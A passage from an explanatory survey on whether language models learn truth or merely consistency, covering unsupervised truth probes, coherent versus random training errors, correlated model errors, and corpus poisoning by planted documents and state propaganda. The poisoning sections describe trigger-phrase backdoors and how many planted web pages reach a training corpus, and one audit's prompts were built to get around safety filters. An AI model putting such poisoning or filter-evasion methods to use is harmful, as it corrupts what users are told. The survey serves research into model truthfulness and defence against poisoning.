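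*NLI under the Microscope* (2025) checks models by splitting a conclusion into parts and comparing the judgments. If the conclusion follows from the premise, every part must follow too. If the conclusion contradicts the premise, the rules require at least one part to contradict it. This second rule works for most ordinary sentences but fails for the example with the teams. Given that everyone is on one of two teams, "Ann, Bo and Cy are all on different teams from one another" is impossible, yet each of its three parts is possible by itself, so a model that judged the sentence and its parts correctly would break the rule.

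### Contrast-consistent search

Researchers have also tried to use consistency without asking a model whether a claim is true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS trains a probe on a model's activations, like the probes for truth directions described earlier, but instead of labelled examples it uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

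CCS takes yes-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two copies of each, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". The researchers run both versions through the language model and record its activations. The two sets of activations differ partly because the final words differ. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

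A linear probe then turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, which should represent the probability that the answer is true. If p⁺ is the number for "Yes" and p⁻ the number for "No", the loss for one question is:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the loss includes a second term, which is small only if the probe gives at least one of the answers a probability near 0. Training adjusts the probe to minimize the average loss over all questions.

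| p⁺ for "Yes" | p⁻ for "No" | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The first two rows have the same loss, although "cats are mammals" is true according to one and false according to the other. A probe that gets every question wrong has the same loss as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading of the probe was more accurate, which requires some labels. They suggest that statements joined by "and" could in principle identify the correct reading without labels. This is possible because truth and falsehood aren't interchangeable in such statements, since joining a true claim to a false one always gives a false claim.

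They tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about short passages. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave an accuracy of 62.8%, or 67.2% after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS did not recover.

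CCS also stayed accurate when the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The prompt mostly didn't mislead the other models, so this result comes from a single model. Still, it suggests that a model can imitate false text while its activations encode the right answer.

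### Other features that satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many features other than truth are consistent across a statement and its negation, while the method depends on there being few. Take any feature that sorts questions into two groups, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Let h be 1 for questions in one group and 0 for the rest, and consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term of the loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which is 0. The second is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0, so a probe based on letter count achieves the lowest possible loss.

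The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can compute them from the activations. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. On the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, CCS probes dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Many instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. Others did not, although the probes differed only in their random starting point.

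A more realistic version inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive." The probes then predicted Alice's opinion and ignored the review. They may not have detected an opinion, since they could have produced the same results by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt. In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers only about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt left out her answer to the final question, but almost half the CCS probes predicted that she would get it wrong if it was about a company.

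Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two methods agreed on more answers than their accuracies alone would explain. An earlier analysis that they cite found PCA to be 97% to 98% as effective as CCS. So most of CCS's success seems to come from comparing "Yes" with "No" and finding a prominent difference, with the consistency requirement adding little.

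In ordinary prompts, truth may well be the most prominent difference left once the final word is removed. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS assumes this. Its method sorts the activations into clusters and adjusts each cluster separately. In the banana test, this would subtract one average from the "Banana" prompts and another from the "Shed" prompts, which removes much of the difference between them. But the adjustment by itself doesn't identify which of the remaining features is truth.

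More consistency rules might not solve the problem either. The beliefs of a political group or a fictional character can be as consistent as the truth, and representing them helps a model of web text predict what people write. Burns has argued that a model probably has only a few features that are consistent in this way, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many. If models represent sources as personas, as Joshi and colleagues propose, that would favour Farquhar and colleagues' view.

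### Internal coherence maximization

A later method adds plausibility to the consistency check. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, call it internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It takes a set of claims and looks for true and false labels that fit together according to a language model. The score for a complete set of labels is:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

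To calculate mutual predictability, the program hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records the log probability the model gives to the hidden label, then adds up the results. α sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. The researchers wrote simple rules that define contradictions, for example that two different answers to a maths problem can't both be true.

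The paper illustrates the score with four claims. One says that honesty is more harmless than lying, and another says the opposite. The other two compare writing correct code with hacking the tests that check it, again in opposite directions. The claims can be labelled true or false in 16 ways, but only four of these give different labels to the claims in each opposite pair. Of those four, the labelling that favours both honesty and correct code scores highest, because the model has learned what "harmless" means. The score also helps with the problem of direction in CCS, since swapping every "true" and "false" would make the labels harder for the model to predict.

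Checking every possible labelling would take far too long, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with a few randomly labelled claims, typically eight. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes if the score falls, to avoid getting stuck. When all the starting labels were deliberately wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA dropped only moderately, because the search could correct them later.

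Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The table compares the results with CCS and with fine-tuning on labels from people, which for the first two tasks are the correct answers:

| Task | CCS | ICM | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Judging answers to TruthfulQA questions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
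| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The TruthfulQA result matters most here. If mutual predictability favoured whatever people say most often, ICM should have done badly on popular misconceptions. A 70-billion-parameter model evidently contains enough information to separate many misconceptions from facts, and ICM extracted it without being given labels. It is less clear what the labels ICM assigned had in common. As with Alpaca, the model could have learned that the right answer tends to contradict the question. Wen and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the test was in Llama's training data, because they had no access to that data.

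Removing the logical consistency rules made accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. The rules were essential for the task of choosing between replies, because without them the search almost always gave every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's performance, and suggest that it enforces more complicated kinds of consistency than their rules can express. The rules compare only two labels at a time, so they wouldn't catch a cycle in which one reply beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first.

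*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. In this theory, they favour answers with short descriptions, and the trained model's probabilities determine the length of each description. A label to which the model assigns probability 1/2 takes one bit to describe, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. The paper argues that this is the best general preference when labels are scarce. But the preference depends entirely on what the model has already learned, so a false belief that fits the rest of its training text could take fewer bits to describe than the truth.

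ICM also can't find a concept that the model doesn't associate with the task. Wen and colleagues built pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and prompted the model only to pick the better poem. ICM did no better than chance. No method could have identified this preference without labels, but a similar problem arises if the model has learned the right concept but another is more salient.

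### When truth is not the most prominent feature

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that situation in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. Instead of ICM, they used a related method that takes less compute and repeatedly asks a model to label claims using its own previous labels as examples. Earlier work had found this method's labels about as accurate as ICM's. They also tested CCS, PCA and a probe trained on easy labelled statements, such as claims that one number is larger than another.

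One dataset contained statements by American politicians and other public figures that fact-checkers had rated for accuracy. Each statement also had a political leaning, unrelated to whether it was true. Most methods did well when prompted to classify the statements by political leaning, but badly when prompted to classify them by factual correctness, because they still sorted them by politics. In another test, the researchers randomly chose one of two solutions to a maths problem and gave it extra punctuation, a different tense or a character's approval. The more prominent the added feature was to the model, the more accuracy fell.

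Earlier tests had also mostly used equal numbers of true and false claims. A corpus is unlikely to be so balanced, and no method performed reliably when the training examples were nearly all true or nearly all false. CCS may fail partly because it first subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" example. If "Yes" is the true answer to every question, that average includes whatever marks a statement as true, so subtracting it removes the truth signal along with the effect of the word "Yes".

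The third difficulty was questions with no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political opinions and tested whether the methods would give high confidence on the maths and low confidence on the opinions. Again, no method did this reliably. Combining several probes, or adding easy labelled examples to the unlabelled ones, helped only partly.

These results fit what Farquhar and colleagues found in 2023. A method that uses no labels can recover truth from a model when truth is the most prominent way to divide the claims. The most prominent division depends on the model, the claims and the prompt, and checking whether it matches truth usually requires at least a few labels.

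### Coherence among independent reports

Philosophers ask more generally whether the fact that several claims fit together well is a reason to think they are true. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson, in *Against Coherence* (2005), use probability to study this question. They imagine independent witnesses who each report one claim, and ask how likely it is that all the claims are true.

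In the model that Bovens and Hartmann use, a witness reports a claim with probability p if it is true and q if it is false. Let x be q/p, so that x is 0 for a perfect witness and 1 for one whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. Let a₀ be the probability, before anyone reports, that all the claims are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and so on. Each false claim multiplies the probability of getting the full set of reports by x. For three claims, the probability that all are true, given the reports, is therefore:

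a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

If x is 1, the denominator sums to 1 and the result is a₀. Reports from such witnesses add nothing, however well they fit together, just as votes add nothing when their sources do no better than chance.

With better witnesses, fitting together does help, but no single ranking of stories by how well they fit together works for all witnesses. Suppose two stories each consist of three claims, with these probabilities before any reports:

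| | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly one false | 0% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 90% | 0% |
| All three false | 0% | 70% |
| All true, given reports with x = 0.1 | 92% | 83% |
| All true, given reports with x = 0.5 | 31% | 35% |

Good witnesses rarely make even one mistake, so the main danger is a story that could be wrong in only one place, and story 1 ranks higher. Poor witnesses are fairly likely to make two mistakes, and story 2 ranks higher. The claims in each story and the logical relations between them are the same in both cases, so no score based on the story alone can always rank the two correctly. Bovens and Hartmann prove a general result of this kind, and Olsson reaches a similar conclusion.

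The argument assumes independent witnesses, and neither CCS nor ICM has them. All the labels in ICM come from one model with one training corpus, so an error in that corpus can affect many labels at once. The labels' consistency is evidence about how the model organizes its claims, but it is evidence of truth only to the extent that the corpus was reliable on the subject.

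## False claims that agree with each other

Most of the methods described so far work better when false claims disagree with each other, because votes for wrong answers are then split among different answers, and checks of logical consistency find contradictions. False claims like these are random errors, which nobody could predict from the other false claims in the corpus. Coherent errors share a rule or story with other false claims. For example, someone who always forgets to carry when adding will get 27 + 15 = 32 and 38 + 46 = 74, and anyone who knows the habit can predict the next wrong answer.

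*Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth* (Krestnikov, 2026) directly tests how training handles the two kinds of error. Krestnikov released the preprint in March 2026 and has since revised it heavily. He trained small transformers from scratch on step-by-step solutions to problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. In the main corpus, each of 5,000 problems appears twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, and nothing in the text marks which solution is correct.

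The two versions of this corpus differ only in their errors. In the random version, a program put a plausible error into one step, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the coherent version, it applied one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c instead of ab + ac, to every problem of the same type.

### Measuring a preference for the truth

Krestnikov's first version relied on counting how often a trained model gave the right solution a higher probability than a wrong one. This pairwise comparison is misleading when a problem has many possible errors.

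Suppose that half the solutions in the corpus are right, and that a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over 12 wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about 0.042, so the right answer is 12 times as likely as any one of them. But the model has no preference for truth, because the probability it gives the right answer just matches the share of right solutions in the corpus.

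In the revised version, Krestnikov lists every wrong answer that the error program could have produced for a problem and adds up their probabilities:

share of the truth = P(right) / [P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + … + P(wrongₙ)]

In the example this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. A result above 50% means the model gives the truth more probability than you would expect from its frequency in the corpus. A single false rule produces only one wrong answer per problem, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

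The pairwise comparison is still useful for some purposes. The model in the example rejects each false answer in the weakest sense, by giving it less probability than the true one, so a user who always takes the most probable answer will get the right one. The summed share measures whether training favours the truth beyond the effect of errors being scattered across different answers.

### Random errors and a single false rule

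The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, assigned 59.0% of the probability to the truth when the errors were random. The truth was more probable in 87.4% of pairwise comparisons, but that figure makes the preference look much stronger than it is. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the model assigned 48.8% to the truth, close to the 50% expected from frequency alone.

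A model that predicted the corpus perfectly would give the truth a probability of exactly 50% in both cases. The extra nine points against random errors must therefore come from imperfect learning, since the loss doesn't reward them. Perhaps the rules of algebra are easier to learn than the full range of possible errors, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause.

The extra share also depends on the size of the model. The table shows results for random errors in the main corpus and in a second corpus, where each problem appears with only one solution, right or wrong:

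| Parameters | Pairs won by the truth, main corpus | Truth's share, main corpus | Truth's share, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% | 50.2% |
| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% | 57.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% | 59.4% |

A small model can give the truth a low share without preferring falsehood, because a model that can't do the algebra will give some probability to wrong answers whatever its corpus contains. When Krestnikov trained models on a related corpus with no errors, the truth's share should have been 100%, but it was 99.7% at 86 million parameters and only 64.1% at 3.5 million.

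He also let the models write out their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next character. The 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with coherent ones. Some of this gap could again come from random errors splitting their probability, but a user would notice it.

Random errors do less damage even when they outnumber the truth. With four random errors for every correct solution, 20% of the solutions were correct, but the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct ones 36.1% of the probability, and they won 76.3% of pairwise comparisons.

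Coherent errors don't need such numbers. Krestnikov varied their frequency in models with 3.5 million parameters:

| Share of solutions that follow the false rule | Pairs won by the false answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% |
| 60% | 72.2% |
| 70% | 85.3% |
| 80% | 90.4% |

A model that matched the corpus exactly would prefer the false answer in every pair as soon as the false rule passed 50%. The model here also favors the more common rule, but its preference shifts gradually, probably because the estimates of such a small model vary from problem to problem.

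### False answers that a model can predict

A coherent error is simpler to describe than a random one, has fewer variants and is easier to predict. To separate these properties, Krestnikov trained larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, on errors that fell between the two. In one kind of error, the last digit of one of the numbers determined which offset from a fixed table of ten was added to the right product. If that digit was 3, for example, the answer might always be 7 too high. A model can learn this pattern, though it is more complicated than a single false rule.

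The table shows the truth's share against all the wrong answers possible in each condition:

| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | 418 million | 1.12 billion | 2.16 billion | 3.08 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8% | 55.5% | 54.5% | 56.6% |
| By one false rule | 50.2% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 49.3% |
| By the last digit of one number | 44.7% | 43.8% | 43.1% | 43.7% |
| No wrong answers in the corpus | 97.9% | 98.1% | 96.4% | 99.0% |

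When the choice of offset depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the truth's share was about 49% in models with 474 million parameters. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem in a way that no model learned, the share rose to about 55%, as with random errors. So the truth seems to be protected when the model can't predict which false answer will come next, and even a wide variety of false answers is not enough if they follow a pattern it can learn.

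The figures of around 44% are harder to interpret, because they could mean that the model has moved towards the false system or only that it has become less sure of the right answer. In the models with 474 million parameters, the right answer still got about 65% of the probability when compared with only the wrong answer that the digit selects. Together with the summed share of 43%, this implies very roughly that a quarter of the probability went to that wrong answer and a third to other wrong answers, so the model had only partly learned the pattern.

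### Name swaps in Wikipedia

Krestnikov also tested ordinary text by taking Wikipedia paragraphs and replacing names and dates consistently, as if every mention of France became Brazil. Half the training text was true and half was altered. When models with 3.5 to 86 million parameters were then tested on pairs of true and altered versions of new paragraphs, they preferred the true version in 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they did not reject the altered version either.

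With random replacements, the true version scored better than the false one in about 70% of pairs. Krestnikov draws no conclusion from this, because a typical paragraph contained eight names or dates, which allows a very large number of false versions. Even a model with no tendency to favor true statements would score the true version better in nearly every pair.

In real text, a false theory usually touches on facts that other documents describe, which might expose the theory as false. Krestnikov added checking steps to some of the problems with a false rule, so that the solutions depended on results from other areas of maths. The truth then won 70.9% of pairs in the smallest models, up from 47.2%, and 60.5% in the largest, up from 51.4%. He measured only pairwise wins here, so the rise may be another artefact of splitting. The experiment is worth repeating with the summed share, because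 much of the hope that models can reject coherent falsehoods depends on checks like these.

### How far to trust these results

A consistent false rule can go unpenalized, but one such rule did lose probability. In a separate set of runs, Krestnikov varied how many constants a model had to memorize to reproduce the false answers. With only one constant, the truth got 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million, although the errors were perfectly consistent. He does not know which property of this rule made the difference.

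The summed share also led him to withdraw three claims from the first version. One was that models favour the truth more strongly when the false system takes longer to describe. As the number of false rules in that experiment rose from one to ten, the truth's pairwise wins rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, but its summed share fell from 47.9% to 38.7%, so the apparent preference came from splitting. Another was that coherent errors can beat the truth at equal frequency, which turned out to happen because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The third was that models of every size prefer the truth to random errors.

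The experiments come from one author, and nearly all of them use one family of maths problems. The largest models are far smaller than commercial ones, and models with more than a billion parameters had only two repetitions per condition. The summed share also requires a list of every possible wrong answer, which rarely exists for ordinary text.

Still, the central result is expected, since the training loss pushes a model towards the frequencies in its corpus. Krestnikov's contribution is to show that this also holds for a false rule on new problems, where the model has to work out the false answer itself.

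### Common misconceptions

Many real misconceptions lead people to the same wrong answer, such as that Sydney is Australia's capital. Others are part of a larger story. Someone who thinks the moon landing was a hoax will probably also believe that photographs were faked and witnesses silenced, and each of these claims makes the others more plausible.

Lin, Hilton and Evans designed TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat falsehoods that many people believe. It has 817 questions in 38 categories. Its design rests on the idea that making a model larger does not by itself stop it from repeating such falsehoods, because a model that gets better at predicting human text also gets better at predicting the mistakes in it.

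Models have improved since then. In 2025, TruthfulQA's developers released a new version that offers one right and one wrong answer per question. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that current models come close to human performance on it. The top score on a public leaderboard was only 66.9% in May 2026, but it belonged to a small model, Granite 3.3 8B Instruct, so the leaderboard is probably weak evidence of how the strongest systems perform.

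High scores on TruthfulQA don't show that pretraining taught the models to reject misconceptions. Developers train their models further after pretraining, often with human feedback, and articles that debunk a misconception may outnumber those that repeat it. TruthfulQA doesn't record how often each claim appears in a training corpus, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

It also has flaws as a test. In the original multiple-choice format, a small classifier that never saw the questions could come close to the best scores by finding the odd answer out and eliminating paraphrases. The 2025 version removed these shortcuts but left others. Namjoo and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify the right answers 68.9% of the time using only six surface features, such as length, number of negations and amount of hedging. Without the count of negations, this fell to 62.5%.

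Negation helps because the questions ask about misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial. Namjoo and colleagues point out that this follows naturally from the subject and isn't necessarily a mistake in the wording. But a model could then score higher by learning to contradict, which could also explain why Alpaca improved after truthful fine-tuning.

Namjoo and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the answers alone and it scored 83%. This result is harder to attribute to style, because a model that knows the facts can often recognize a false answer without reading the question. Namjoo and colleagues have released a cleaned set of 476 question pairs on which their six features perform close to chance.

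### Errors that AI models share

Language models are a growing source of text on the web. If ten websites publish articles by ten different models, a count of sources would include all ten, and deduplication would not remove any because the wording differs. Whether they should count as ten independent sources depends on whether the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer, using questions from two public leaderboards. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, they did so 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong answers would have given 33%. On a leaderboard of 349 models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

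Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Making the individual models more accurate may therefore improve the reliability of a vote among them less than one would predict from their scores.

Correlated errors can substantially weaken agreement between models as evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose that two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions, and both give the same wrong answer on 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3). When they agree, they are right 94% of the time. Now suppose that the same questions are hard for both, so both are wrong on 20% of questions instead of 9%, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases. Both are then right on 60% of questions and agree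 on a wrong answer on 12%, so when they agree, they are right only 83% of the time.

Kim and colleagues' figure measures only how often wrong answers match, not how often the models are wrong on the same questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that combines the two. It takes the questions that at least one of two models gets wrong and calculates the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In the example above, this share would be 6% with independent errors and 30% with shared ones.

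Shared errors also affect developers who use one model to check another's claims. Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, and the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. When the judge and the model being judged gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it as correct. A developer who filters a corpus with a language model would presumably let through errors the filter shares with the model that wrote the text.

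However, some apparent errors are caused by mistakes in the answer key. *MMLU-Pro* is a harder version of the MMLU test, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 of its roughly 12,000 questions that all 37 models tested got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. For six of those seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Nearly unanimous agreement was good evidence of a faulty key, but such agreement was rare, and the key was right for most of the questions that every model missed. Faulty keys could also explain some of the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

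These studies use multiple-choice exam questions. Free text allows more ways to be wrong, which should reduce exact matches, but models may still tend to repeat the same misconceptions. How much this affects training depends on how much of the corpus is written by models and how often that text contains errors, and exam results don't measure either.

### How much planted text it takes

People can also deliberately add false claims that agree with each other to a corpus. Researchers call this data poisoning, and they disagree more about how much false text it takes than about whether it works.

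In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on the Pile by replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to repeat medical errors.

A share that small may still be a lot of text in a very large corpus. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether the share or the absolute number of planted documents matters. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. The planted documents taught each model to write gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared.

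About 250 documents were enough at every model size, but 100 were not. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so its 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

The trigger-phrase result does not show that 250 documents can make a model believe any false claim. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no other text competes with the planted documents. A false claim about Australia's capital would compete with every sentence that names Canberra as the capital. Krestnikov's frequency results suggest that it then matters how often each rival claim appears relative to the other, and this ratio changes as the amount of true text grows. A false claim about an obscure subject,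 more like the trigger phrase, has little text to compete with, so a small number of documents might be enough, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

Repetition alone also seems to have limits. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an existing open model, on documents stating 40 false facts. The model accepted 8% of them after one document per fact, 28% after 100 and 32% after 500.

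Planted text also has to make it from the web into the finished corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates the chance at about 0.13% for text planted on a web page. Getting 250 documents into a corpus would then take between 100,000 and a million pages, which the paper describes as feasible with automation. Quality filters didn't appear to rate the planted text lower than other text, as expected if they judge style rather than truth.

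### State media in training text

The strongest evidence on coordinated text in real corpora concerns state media in China. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 articles from an official news app. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training corpus, for long passages that also appeared in these articles.

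Matches appeared in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites. Counting websites would therefore make one author's claims look widely supported, and discounting official domains would miss most of the copies.

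Commercial models had evidently trained on such text. Given the first ten words of a distinctive twenty-word phrase from it, they completed the rest correctly 3% to almost 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for common phrases from Chinese web text.

Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B additional pretraining on different kinds of Chinese text to measure the effect on its answers. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted articles answered no and described a "people's democracy". Ordinary web text and unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics had smaller effects.

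This is good evidence that coordinated text can change what a model says about politics. But the experiment measured how favourable the answers were, and a favourable answer need not be false. Llama 2 had seen relatively little Chinese text, so the 6,400 articles probably changed its answers more than they would change those of a model trained on a lot of Chinese. For commercial models, the researchers could only compare answers between languages. Across 37 countries, the models described governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This correlation is consistent with an effect of training text but could have other causes.

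### Propaganda networks and web search

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, which found that the sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than publish original articles. Such copying inflates agreement between sources. Few people visit the sites, so several research groups suspect that the network's real target is chatbots.

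The Decoder reports that NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the stories in 33% of answers. Many readers took this as evidence about training, as Meduza did in *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), but the NewsGuard passage that Meduza quotes refers to "retrieved data".

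The difference matters because many chatbots search the web before they answer and add the results to the prompt. A false article can then affect an answer even if the model never saw it in training. Models give weight to repetition in a prompt, as described earlier, so several copies of the article in the search results may increase its effect. The company that runs the chatbot can block a website from its search results at any time, but removing what a model has learned from training text is much harder and may require retraining.

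Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's findings. They note that NewsGuard didn't publish its full set of prompts, used obscure questions designed to get around safety filters, and counted answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as disinformation. In their own audit, they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, repeating each from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Pravda websites were cited in 34 answers, or 8%, and four of those used the citation to support the claim.

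Nearly all the citations came from Copilot, and nearly all were in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to data voids, which are subjects with little reliable text, rather than to successful manipulation. When nobody else has written about an alleged laboratory in Armenia, a search will return whatever text exists.

The audit was small and ran on a single day in April 2025, with chatbots that are now out of date. The two explanations it compares can also both be true. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people may create data voids on purpose, and Lawfare describes how a false story can fill one after spreading across many fringe websites. False claims can easily outnumber true ones in a data void, but doing so on a well-covered subject would take far more text.

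The chatbots could search the web, so neither audit shows what the models had learned in training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, looked at training text more directly. It found about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That number is tiny next to the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, and a page in Common Crawl may never reach a finished training corpus.

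DFRLab then tested a version of Llama 3.1 405B without chat training by giving it the opening sentence of known propaganda articles to see whether it would complete them. The model reproduced, almost word for word, a false story about biological laboratories in Ukraine that RT, the Russian state broadcaster, published in 2023. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times that year. But the model could not reproduce text from a website of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta's filters may have removed those pages, or the model may have been trained on them without memorizing them.

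The same test can't yet be run on Pravda (most of its articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023).

Completing an article from its first sentence also shows only that a model has memorized the text. The model might still call the story false if asked about it directly. DFRLab did not test whether the RT article had changed the model's answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine.

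## True claims that are rarely stated

A few planted articles can dominate a subject that hardly anyone writes about. A model or filter can also make the opposite error and reject a true claim because few documents state it.

Suppose a developer extracts 10,000 claims from a corpus, of which 500 are false. Of the false claims, 60% appear only once, compared with 20% of the true ones. The developer drops every claim that appears only once:

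| | True | False | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 9,500 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Dropped | 1,900 | 300 | 13.6% |
| Kept | 7,600 | 200 | 2.6% |

The filter removes most of the false claims, but it also removes more than six true claims for each false one. Appearing only once triples the odds that a claim is false, but only from 1:19 to 3:19, so the claim is still probably true. The filter would remove more false claims than true ones only if single appearances were more than 19 times as common among false claims as among true ones. The 200 false claims that remain all appear more than once, and they include any popular misconceptions.

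The count is more useful when combined with another cue. Suppose that 240 of the 300 false claims that appear once are on careless pages, but only 190 of the 1,900 true claims that appear once are. Dropping only these 430 claims leaves 2.7% of the corpus's claims false. That is almost as low as the share left by dropping every claim that appears once, and it loses a tenth as many true claims.

Checking claims against a language model's plausibility estimates involves a similar trade-off. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that keeps a large model's output close to that of a much smaller one, to reduce the risk of reproducing copyrighted text. The researchers applied it to biographies written by Llama 3.1 70B. As they loosened the constraint, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people but slowly for obscure ones. Accuracy also levelled off at a lower point for obscure people,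 because the large model is unreliable about them.

### Rare answers and common rivals

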